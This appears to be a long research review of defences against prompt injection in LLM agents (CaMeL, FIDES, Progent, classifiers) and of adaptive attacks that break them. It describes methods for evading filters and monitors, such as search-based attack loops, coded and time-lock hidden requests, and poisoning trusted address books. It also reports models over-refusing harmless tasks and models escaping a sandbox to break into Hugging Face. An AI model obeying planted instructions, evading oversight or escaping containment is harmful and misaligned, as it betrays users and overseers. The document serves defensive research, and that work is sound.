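| Permissions from the user's task | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Taint tracking, emails in the prompt | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Taint tracking, emails hidden from the planning model | Never proposed | Never proposed | Allowed |

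How well a boundary blocks attacks depends on how it is coded as well as on its type. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 attack variants. A tool allow-list would have let through 27 of them, simple argument checks 18, careful argument checks 6, and task permissions combined with a flow rule 1.

### How CaMeL turns a request into a program

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is the best-known system that hides outside text from the planner. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the office assistant, the program might look like this:

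```
emails = read_inbox(senders="suppliers", period="this week")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="colleague", body=summary)
```

The planner finishes the program before the system opens any emails. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line, makes the tool calls and stores the results. The `ask_reader` line calls a second language model that can read the emails but has no tools. Instructions planted in an email reach only this reader. They may corrupt the summary, but they can't add a database query because the program is already written.

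Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the split between a planner and a reader in 2023. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the CaMeL researchers found a gap in that design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a summary to whoever requested it in the latest email. The planner writes the right program, but the reader has to find the address, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The program then uses the correct tool but sends the summary to the attacker.

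CaMeL closes this gap by tracking every value in the program. Tags on each value record its sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a short policy function, which returns "allow" or "deny". An email policy could allow body text from an untrusted source but require the recipient's address to come from the user's request or the company address book. If the address came from an email, the system can ask the user to approve it.

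The split also helps privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a company could run a small reader model on its own machines and rent a stronger planner. The planner's provider would then see the request but none of the mail.

### Variations on the design

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted values but lets the planner work step by step. It replaces a tool result with a variable name only if the result is less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has already seen. The planner therefore still sees harmless details, which helps it choose the next action.

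FIDES can also let small amounts of untrusted information through. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner only needs to be told whether there is a request, so a separate model reads the emails and may answer only "true" or "false". A policy can allow the planner to act on that answer because an attacker can't fit new instructions into one bit, though they can still use it to create an unwanted calendar entry. A second query extracts the date and time and passes them directly to the calendar tool, without showing them to the planner.

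CaMeLoT, from September 2026, checks a CaMeL program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path execution could take, and software called a model checker tests each path against rules about order and timing. For example, a security team can require its agent to confirm an alert before cutting a computer off the network. The team can also require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident before finishing, which no check of a single tool call can enforce. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and repairs the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it rejects some safe programs.

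CoDA, a newer system described in *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), enforces the policy while the model generates text. It uses diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. At each refinement, CoDA finds the sensitive parts of the tool call, such as the recipient, and restricts them to values that the policy permits. When the researchers supplied correct policies, no attack succeeded, even when attackers tailored their text to the defence. In principle, though, steering a model towards permitted values could turn a hijacked call into a permitted one that the user never wanted, whereas a monitor would block the hijacked call.

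### Simpler designs

Many organisations don't need an agent that can handle any request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. The paper describes six patterns that limit what an agent can do. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

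| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The content of those calls, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
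| Dual model | A planner handles outside data only by variable name, and a reader without tools processes it | The values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first action, which the model chooses from the prompt |

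Context minimisation is the only one of these that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed mainly to guard against the user. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, the system deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone. This helps when the harm would be in the reply. It wouldn't stop the fraudster in case B, who wants the assistant to write and send deceptive emails, because the harm is in the task itself.

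In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers people who connect their own tools a rule they can apply without special software. An agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The office assistant would break the rule even without the customer database, because an inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers. The office can't remove either without losing the inbox, so it would have to remove the assistant's ability to send data out.

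Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A job that needs all three requires human supervision or another reliable check. Unlike Willison's rule, this one restricts an agent that reads web pages and can change settings on a company's servers, even if it can't send data out. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one with no access to private data could post spam after reading a malicious page.

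Commercial products now include several of these limits. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Text planted by an attacker can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security described the mode as a tool for people at higher risk and said it disables some features. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, concluded from this that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

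Anthropic uses a narrower rule in Claude's chat product. The tool that fetches web pages may open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned, so planted text can't make Claude build and open an address containing private data. Anthropic had to remove an exception for links on pages already fetched after a researcher exploited it. The security company Lakera sells *Agent Behavior Defense*, which combines a simpler rule, a fixed list of allowed or forbidden tools, with a learned detector that judges whether the user's request justifies a tool call.

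### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that trusted information fixes a plan in advance and the agent's tool calls can't depart from it. Untrusted data may still decide between branches already in the plan. If the plan is to warn the warehouse whenever a supplier reports a delay, a false report will trigger a warning. An attacker can also plant a false bank account number that ends up in a summary. CaMeL's data policies limit who receives information but don't ensure that it is true.

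This protection depends on every action passing through the monitor. Users can run Progent as a proxy, a go-between that doesn't require changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues tested it, doesn't check replies to the user because it doesn't treat them as actions with consequences. FIDES also can't hide everything an observer might infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

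The policy also has to be correct, because a monitor will reliably enforce even a rule that is too permissive, such as one that lets the assistant email anyone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

Finally, the system has to label trusted and untrusted inputs correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can go wrong when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Their coordinating agent received the full details of job applicants from a database agent, had its reader model summarise them, and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The coordinator had marked the summary as untrusted, but the messaging agent treated everything in its instructions as a request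 from its user. It therefore trusted a command hidden in the database and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached.

Case B violates the same assumption more simply. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all treat the user's request as trusted, so the fraudster's request for deceptive emails produces a valid plan and suitable permissions. Only limits set by someone other than the user can stop it, such as the fixed rules an employer can add in Progent, which override the rules drafted for a task.

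### The cost in lost tasks

The reported drawbacks of most of these systems come from tests on AgentDojo, the test environment for hijacking. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Testers pair each task with the attack goals for its setting, producing 629 test cases in the original version and 949 in a later one. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

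CaMeL solved 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss was larger for FIDES with the older model GPT-4o. Averaged over the four settings, an undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES with its policies about 50%. The ordinary agent with the same policies, but without any data hidden, completed about 42%. In return, successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the hidden variables better than GPT-4o and completed more tasks.

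A strict flow rule makes much of the loss unavoidable. In about 43% of the Slack and banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids. An office that often assigns such tasks should expect larger losses than one that mostly wants summaries.

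FIDES also had an advantage that a real company wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels matched the attacks perfectly. A company has to decide which fields an attacker might control before any attack occurs.

Progent reported a much smaller loss of usefulness. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate per attempt from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, although the test automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Progent lets the agent read outside text and restricts only its tool calls, so the agent can adapt its plan more easily than in CaMeL. However, its guarantee is weaker because planted text can still direct the agent within its permissions.

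Newer models still complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, though the drop is smaller than for older models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator delegates work to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers hadn't set any policies on data, so these losses came only from having to plan before seeing the results.

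The same study makes it harder to say what a company gets for that cost. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against undefended GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent with the newer model. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, however, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks could still work. If planted text did fool the model, CaMeL would still prevent it from adding a tool call, but the benchmark can't measure this protection when the model is never fooled. Fable 5 also refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a prompt injection test, so AgentDojo may no longer measure ordinary usefulness well either.

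### The cost in policies and approvals

Someone also has to prepare the tools and write the policies. CaMeL's planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen, so every tool needs an exact description of what it returns. A company can write those descriptions once for each tool, but it has to update the policies whenever jobs, staff or suppliers change. The CaMeL researchers list this work as a limitation of their system. Willison, with two decades of experience in application security, doubts that ordinary users can think through such policies.

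When a policy doesn't cover an action, systems often ask the user to approve it, which works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the result to support its own automatic review, which it said would have blocked 89% of the commands. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that a rule protects much less if users can approve exceptions to it. An office could have an administrator approve new recipients in advance, but the assistant would then have to wait whenever a legitimate task involved someone new.

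## Why do trained models and classifiers give way to attackers who adapt?

A trained model or classifier responds to the wording of the planted text, so an attacker can keep changing it until some version gets through. When researchers attacked published defences this way, they broke nearly all of them, including many whose designers had reported attack success rates close to zero. A hard rule that limits the office assistant's email to company addresses blocks the same emails however the attacker words the text.

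### Attack as a search

Ordinary training makes a defence good on average. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs behind the training examples, and let $\ell(x)$ measure how badly the defence handles an input $x$. Training lowers the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)],$$

but an attacker who can send any input in a set $A$ looks for the worst one:

$$\max_{x\in A}\ell(x).$$

A classifier can judge 99.9% of typical emails correctly and still miss an attack in a style that its training data never included.

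*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker writes an input, sends it to the defended system, scores the response by how close it came to the goal, and revises the most promising attempts. Suppose a thief is practising on a copy of the office assistant. An email that gets the assistant to open the customer database but not to send the list scores higher than an email it ignores, so the thief bases the next versions on the higher-scoring email.

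Attackers can run this loop in several ways. Gradient methods need access to the model's parameters, which they use to estimate which changes to a text would help. They are also slow. One well-known method queries the model about 256,000 times to refine 20 tokens. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work. Random search varies a pool of attacks and keeps the best. Human attackers read the responses and try to work out why an attempt failed. All of these except gradient methods work for an attacker who can only send inputs and see the results.

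### Repetition and learning

If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^n$, reaches one half when

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{0.69}{p}.$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 tries for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many, or 690. The extra tries are a real obstacle if a person has to write each one, but a small one if a program does.

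Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models over three weeks. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. If each try had an independent 3.2% chance of success, an attacker would need about 22 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

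The formula is only a rough guide because attempts are seldom independent. If 1% of planted emails always work and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An average success rate across many attackers and models hides such differences, so applying the formula to it overstates how much repetition helps. However, attackers who learn from their failures improve their chances on later attempts.

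*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows the effects of both repetition and learning. In 21 scenarios, one language model attacked another, for example by trying to make it reveal a password or accept a paper because of a forged review score. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all the earlier responses, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles.

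| Defender | Battles lost in the first round | Battles lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the 15-round limit. For ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

A test that stopped after one round would have missed almost all of these failures. But the increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. Fifteen independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is close to the Gemini result. The 315 battles per defender are too few to tell a first-round rate of zero from one of nearly 1%. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. With a limit of 15 tries, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier tries and the responses,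 and none of 36 when they couldn't.

Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs, the sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

This matters in case A, where a supplier's email tells the office assistant to send out the customer list. The sender can't see the assistant's responses, but could rent the same model, practise on it and send only the version of the email that worked. The sender would lose some of this advantage by not knowing the office's standing instructions or what the user will ask.

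On three scenarios, letting the defender see earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate per battle from 57.4% to 31.5%. An attacker who can open a new session for every try removes that protection. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks had higher success rates against most models, which suggests that a long conversation sometimes helps the attacker.

An attacker who tries several approaches can find specific weaknesses that the average rates don't show. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted the forged review score in 26 of 60, while GPT-5.4 did once and Opus never did. One added paragraph told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. The paragraph reduced acceptance of the forged score from 13 of 45 battles to none but left password leaks unchanged at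 18 of 45.

The defenders in this benchmark only produced text and had no real tools. The attackers were commercial models that may refuse to try some strategies, so a determined person might do better.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations ran the most thorough adaptive test so far, released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand. In the rates below, a search for a working attack counts as a success even if most of its individual tries failed.

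| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate requests from data | Every case tested |
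| Meta SecAlign | Applies SecAlign's training to larger models | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

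The first three defences change only the prompt. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the test environment for hijacking, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time, using the same kinds of attack that worked on models with no defence. Some presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help against this, because the harmful action is presented as part of carrying out that request.

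Training also failed against adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks during training did produce lasting robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. HarmBench and OpenAI's Atlas browser agent use similar searches in training, so the failure of fixed training sets doesn't necessarily apply to them.

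PIGuard was the most resistant of the classifiers, but it did far worse here than against the ready-made injections in BELLS-O. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notices, with nothing obviously harmful in them. To catch them, a classifier would also have to flag more legitimate mail.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the outside text probably caused them. Even when attackers didn't know about this check, their search found planted text that happened to trigger the harmful call only in the first run, and the attack succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who knew the design could aim for that result deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret reduced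 the success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

Human attackers did best. More than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human entrants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because it counts a success if any one of several hundred people managed it, but it still shows that surviving an automated attack is weak evidence of safety.

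The study doesn't rank the defences, since it didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. Its attackers also had help that outsiders may lack, such as seeing a classifier's confidence score after every attempt. None of the 12 defences was a system like CaMeL, which commits the agent to a plan, written in ordinary code, before the agent reads any outside data.

### Attacks built for one defence

Two earlier studies show how much an attacker gains by tailoring an attack to a particular defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences: three detectors, four changes to the agent's input, and retraining on examples of resisted attacks. The tailored attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases against every defence. With no defence, one of the two agents tested, based on Llama 3 8B,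 had followed simple planted instructions only 9% of the time, so its low rate on simple attacks was a poor guide to how it would do against better ones.

One of the detectors flags text that reads like gibberish, because generic gradient attacks tend to produce it. It caught 65% of the generic attacks but only 1% of those the researchers had adjusted to read naturally. A trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the tailored attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other. In most cases, the attack built for a defence worked best against it.

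Stealing data was harder than causing a single harmful action. On average across the defences, tailored attacks triggered a single harmful action about 90% of the time on one agent and 87% on the other, but completed a theft only 68% and 57% of the time. The theft in case A also needs two steps, a database query and then an email. Zhan and colleagues optimised their attacks only for the first step, so an attacker who optimised for both could probably narrow the gap. The researchers also had full access to both the agent and the detector, which the sender of an email wouldn't have, and they tested each defence separately.

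*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested StruQ and SecAlign, the two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in outside data. *SecAlign* had presented its results as a hint that models secure against prompt injection may be possible. *StruQ* had been more cautious and called for more research on automated attacks. According to Jia and colleagues, both papers had mainly tested one planted instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues instead used many different planted tasks and scored how well the model performed them on a scale from 0 to 1.

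| Attack using a gradient search | StruQ, two benchmarks | SecAlign, two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.80 and 0.88 | 0.24 and 0.72 |
| Tailored to the defence | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

The tailored version exploited a gap in the filtering. Both defences strip only exact copies of the reserved markers that separate the request from the data, so they let through some ordinary tokens that the model represents much like those markers. The tests covered only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other, on one family of small models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Hand-written attacks never scored above 0.16 against either defence. StruQ and SecAlign therefore stop simple attacks, but an attacker with a good search program can get past them.

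Jia and colleagues found that the training also made the models less useful. On ordinary tasks in the same two benchmarks, the undefended model scored 0.65 and 0.45. StruQ reduced these scores to 0.54 and 0.35, and SecAlign to 0.48 and 0.34. The original tests missed the loss because they compared the models' answers with those of an older, quite different model. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links false refusals and weaker reasoning after defence training to shortcuts the model learned. For example, a model that relies on suspicious phrasing to detect attacks would refuse harmless text that contains such phrasing and obey an attack that doesn't.

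A detector can rank examples well and still miss many attacks. Attention Tracker detects hijacking by measuring how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. It ranked attacked text above clean text almost perfectly on two benchmarks, but at its chosen threshold it missed 69% of the attacks on one of them. Attacks tailored to lower the detector's score got past it 66% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark and how much of the text the attacker could change.

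### Is there always a way through?

These experiments don't rule out that better training or a better classifier would withstand attackers who adapt. Several theoretical results show limits to what such improvements can achieve, but each relies on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

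$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the weights, because text that is more typical of one part is evidence for that part. By Bayes' theorem, after a prompt $s$ the odds of the bad part against the good part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If the attacker writes sentences typical of the bad part, each one raises the logarithm of these odds by at least some amount $\beta$ on average. The bad part takes over after roughly $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ sentences. To bring the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's, a prompt of the following length is enough:

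$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

An attacker can therefore bring out any behaviour that keeps some probability, and making the behaviour rarer helps surprisingly little. If training makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only $6.9/\beta$ more sentences. For Llama models, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 and $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ at 18 to 30, which puts $\alpha$ between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. By these estimates, one to six sentences would be enough to bring out the behaviour. For a Llama 2 chat model, the estimate was three sentences, close to the length that worked in an experiment.

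The proof assumes that the bad part of the model stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt becomes. A model that can start behaving badly and then recover may not meet these conditions. The researchers couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they used specially trained models as substitutes. They also measured traits such as agreeableness instead of harmful use of tools. The theorem also doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely, or a separate filter that blocks the attacker's prompt.

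Wolf and colleagues show that an attacker needs more text in total in a conversation than in a single prompt, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the prompt and makes good behaviour more likely again. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that defenders resisted better when they could see their earlier responses.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge the meaning of text. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide from a program's description whether its behaviour has some particular property. A filter therefore can't correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, while real programs run on finite machines. A filter can also still recognise many harmful programs, as antivirus software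 does.

Their second argument applies to text of limited length. Suppose a user and a model agree on a code in which "The meeting is on Tuesday" stands for a forbidden sentence. A filter that checks only the answer can't detect the code. If coded versions of forbidden text also count as forbidden, the filter has to block the sentence about the meeting. Any sentence could stand for a forbidden one in some code, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

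The argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has no access to the code. The second assumption doesn't hold for Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the conversation along with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to such a filter, although the filter may still have to work out what a complicated set of coding instructions will do. They also didn't consider filters that read the model's internal activity. The proof doesn't account for the mistakes real models make when they answer in code, either. Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when it did this in Anthropic's tests. Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating misuse as a security problem and controlling what users and models can access.

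Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Most filters are, because a provider wants them to be cheap. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that anyone else needs a long calculation to open it. One version uses the number

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way to compute it is to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If the sender picks a suitable $t$, the model has time to open the message but the filter doesn't.

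The sender also has to make the locked message look like an ordinary prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices of wording, and in the proof, the sender uses the locked message in place of those choices. The message looks random until someone solves the puzzle, so a fast filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The model recovers the locked message from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.

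This works only if the model is built to look for such messages and obey them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in computer security have become real ones before, such as a flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. They prove that no filtering method can protect every possible model, though filters on normal models may still work. The proof depends on the standard but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles can't be solved faster than intended.

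A simpler version of this problem arises in practice, because a large model can understand disguised requests that a small filter can't. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as capable as the model, but such a filter would be expensive, and its owner would have to make sure that it was trustworthy too. The theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals, so linear probes on its activations might still work, though the proof doesn't show that they would.

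### Measuring the cost of an attack

Even if an attack always exists, a defence can be useful by making it slow and expensive to find. Suppose each independent try costs the attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. On average, the attacker spends $c/p$ to get the first success. If a try costs ten cents and works once in a thousand times, that is $100, which might discourage a bored user but wouldn't stop someone trying to steal a valuable customer list. The defender can raise $c$, for example by closing accounts after failed tries.

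Competitions give a rough idea of what attacks currently cost. Nasr and colleagues ran one with $20,000 in prizes, or $500 for each of its 40 challenges. Gray Swan offered $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. Many entrants presumably also took part for interest or reputation, so a criminal who had to pay for the same work might spend more.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing, as security researchers usually do, and didn't measure the cost of attacks. They accept that a defence can rely on making attacks too expensive, as modern encryption does, but only if the attacks need more computing than current technology can provide. They don't think a defence meets that standard if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Yet they call classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.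 The disagreement is therefore mostly about which attackers a defence has to stop. A government seeking a weapon can easily afford a day of computing, while a fraudster who earns a few dollars per victim may look for an easier target.

A yes-or-no verdict hides this difference, because it puts a filter that fails within minutes in the same category as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming before someone found a universal jailbreak. The number of red-teaming hours before the first success is more informative, and a curve showing the share of successful attacks after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries is better still. Such a curve would have shown that the attackers' success rate in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues was still rising when the test ended.

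Hours of testing should be interpreted with care, however, because skill, tools and feedback can matter more than time. In a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, though bug-bounty participants had failed to find one. Automation also lets one person run many searches at once, so a test that reports only human hours may soon underestimate what an attacker can do for the same money. Reporting the number of tries, the computing power used and what the attackers knew would make results easier to compare.

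The first attacker may need weeks to find an attack that works, but anyone who gets a copy can start from there. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, replayed attacks succeeded again two-thirds of the time. The harm therefore depends largely on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. Two classifiers that each take 1,000 hours to break offer very different protection if one developer needs a day to fix the problem and the other needs three months.

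## What gets past hard rules?

An attacker who can't get past a hard rule by rewording an email may still get past it if the rule is wrong or incomplete, its code checks arguments carelessly, the system treats the attacker's data as trusted, or the software that enforces the rule has a bug. An attacker can also do harm using only actions that the rules permit, and better rules of the same kind won't prevent that.

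### Mistakes in the rules and the software

Suppose the office lets its assistant email only company addresses, and someone later adds a tool for sharing files by link. If nobody writes a rule for the new tool, planted instructions can get the assistant to publish the customer list through it, even though the email rule still works. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for controlling agents' tools, recommends testing rules as programmers test other code, for example with scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author.

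A sensible rule can also fail because of careless code. Code that checks only whether the recipient field contains the company's domain name would accept a list with one colleague and one stranger on it. A careful check would compare the whole domain of every address with the company's.

Taint tracking depends on correct labels. Suppose the email policy trusts every address in the company address book, and the assistant adds new suppliers to the book automatically. A thief can send one harmless email to get into the book, then a second telling the assistant to send the customer list to that address. The recipient check passes because outsiders can add entries to a list that the policy trusts.

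Some systems rely on a language model to work out where data came from, and planted text can mislead it. *SafeFlow* (2026) tested this in a system that tracks data as it moves between agents. Risky actions kept the label marking their data as sensitive 98.3% of the time when nobody targeted the tracking model, and 93.8% of the time when planted text falsely claimed that the action was authorised. The drop is small, but if ordinary code attached the labels, the wording of the text would have no effect on them.

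The software that enforces the rules can also have bugs. For example, a monitor and a mail program may interpret an unusual address differently, so the monitor approves it as a company address but the mail program delivers the email somewhere else. Sandboxes also fail. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped a closed test environment. These bugs are serious but easier to fix than a weakness in a trained model, because a developer can correct the code and confirm that the same attack no longer works.

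### Four monitors against the same attacks

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much a monitor's quality matters. They built a test environment for hijacking, with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read data, and the other seven can make changes, such as sending email, deleting files or adjusting industrial equipment. An attack counts only if an unauthorised action goes through.

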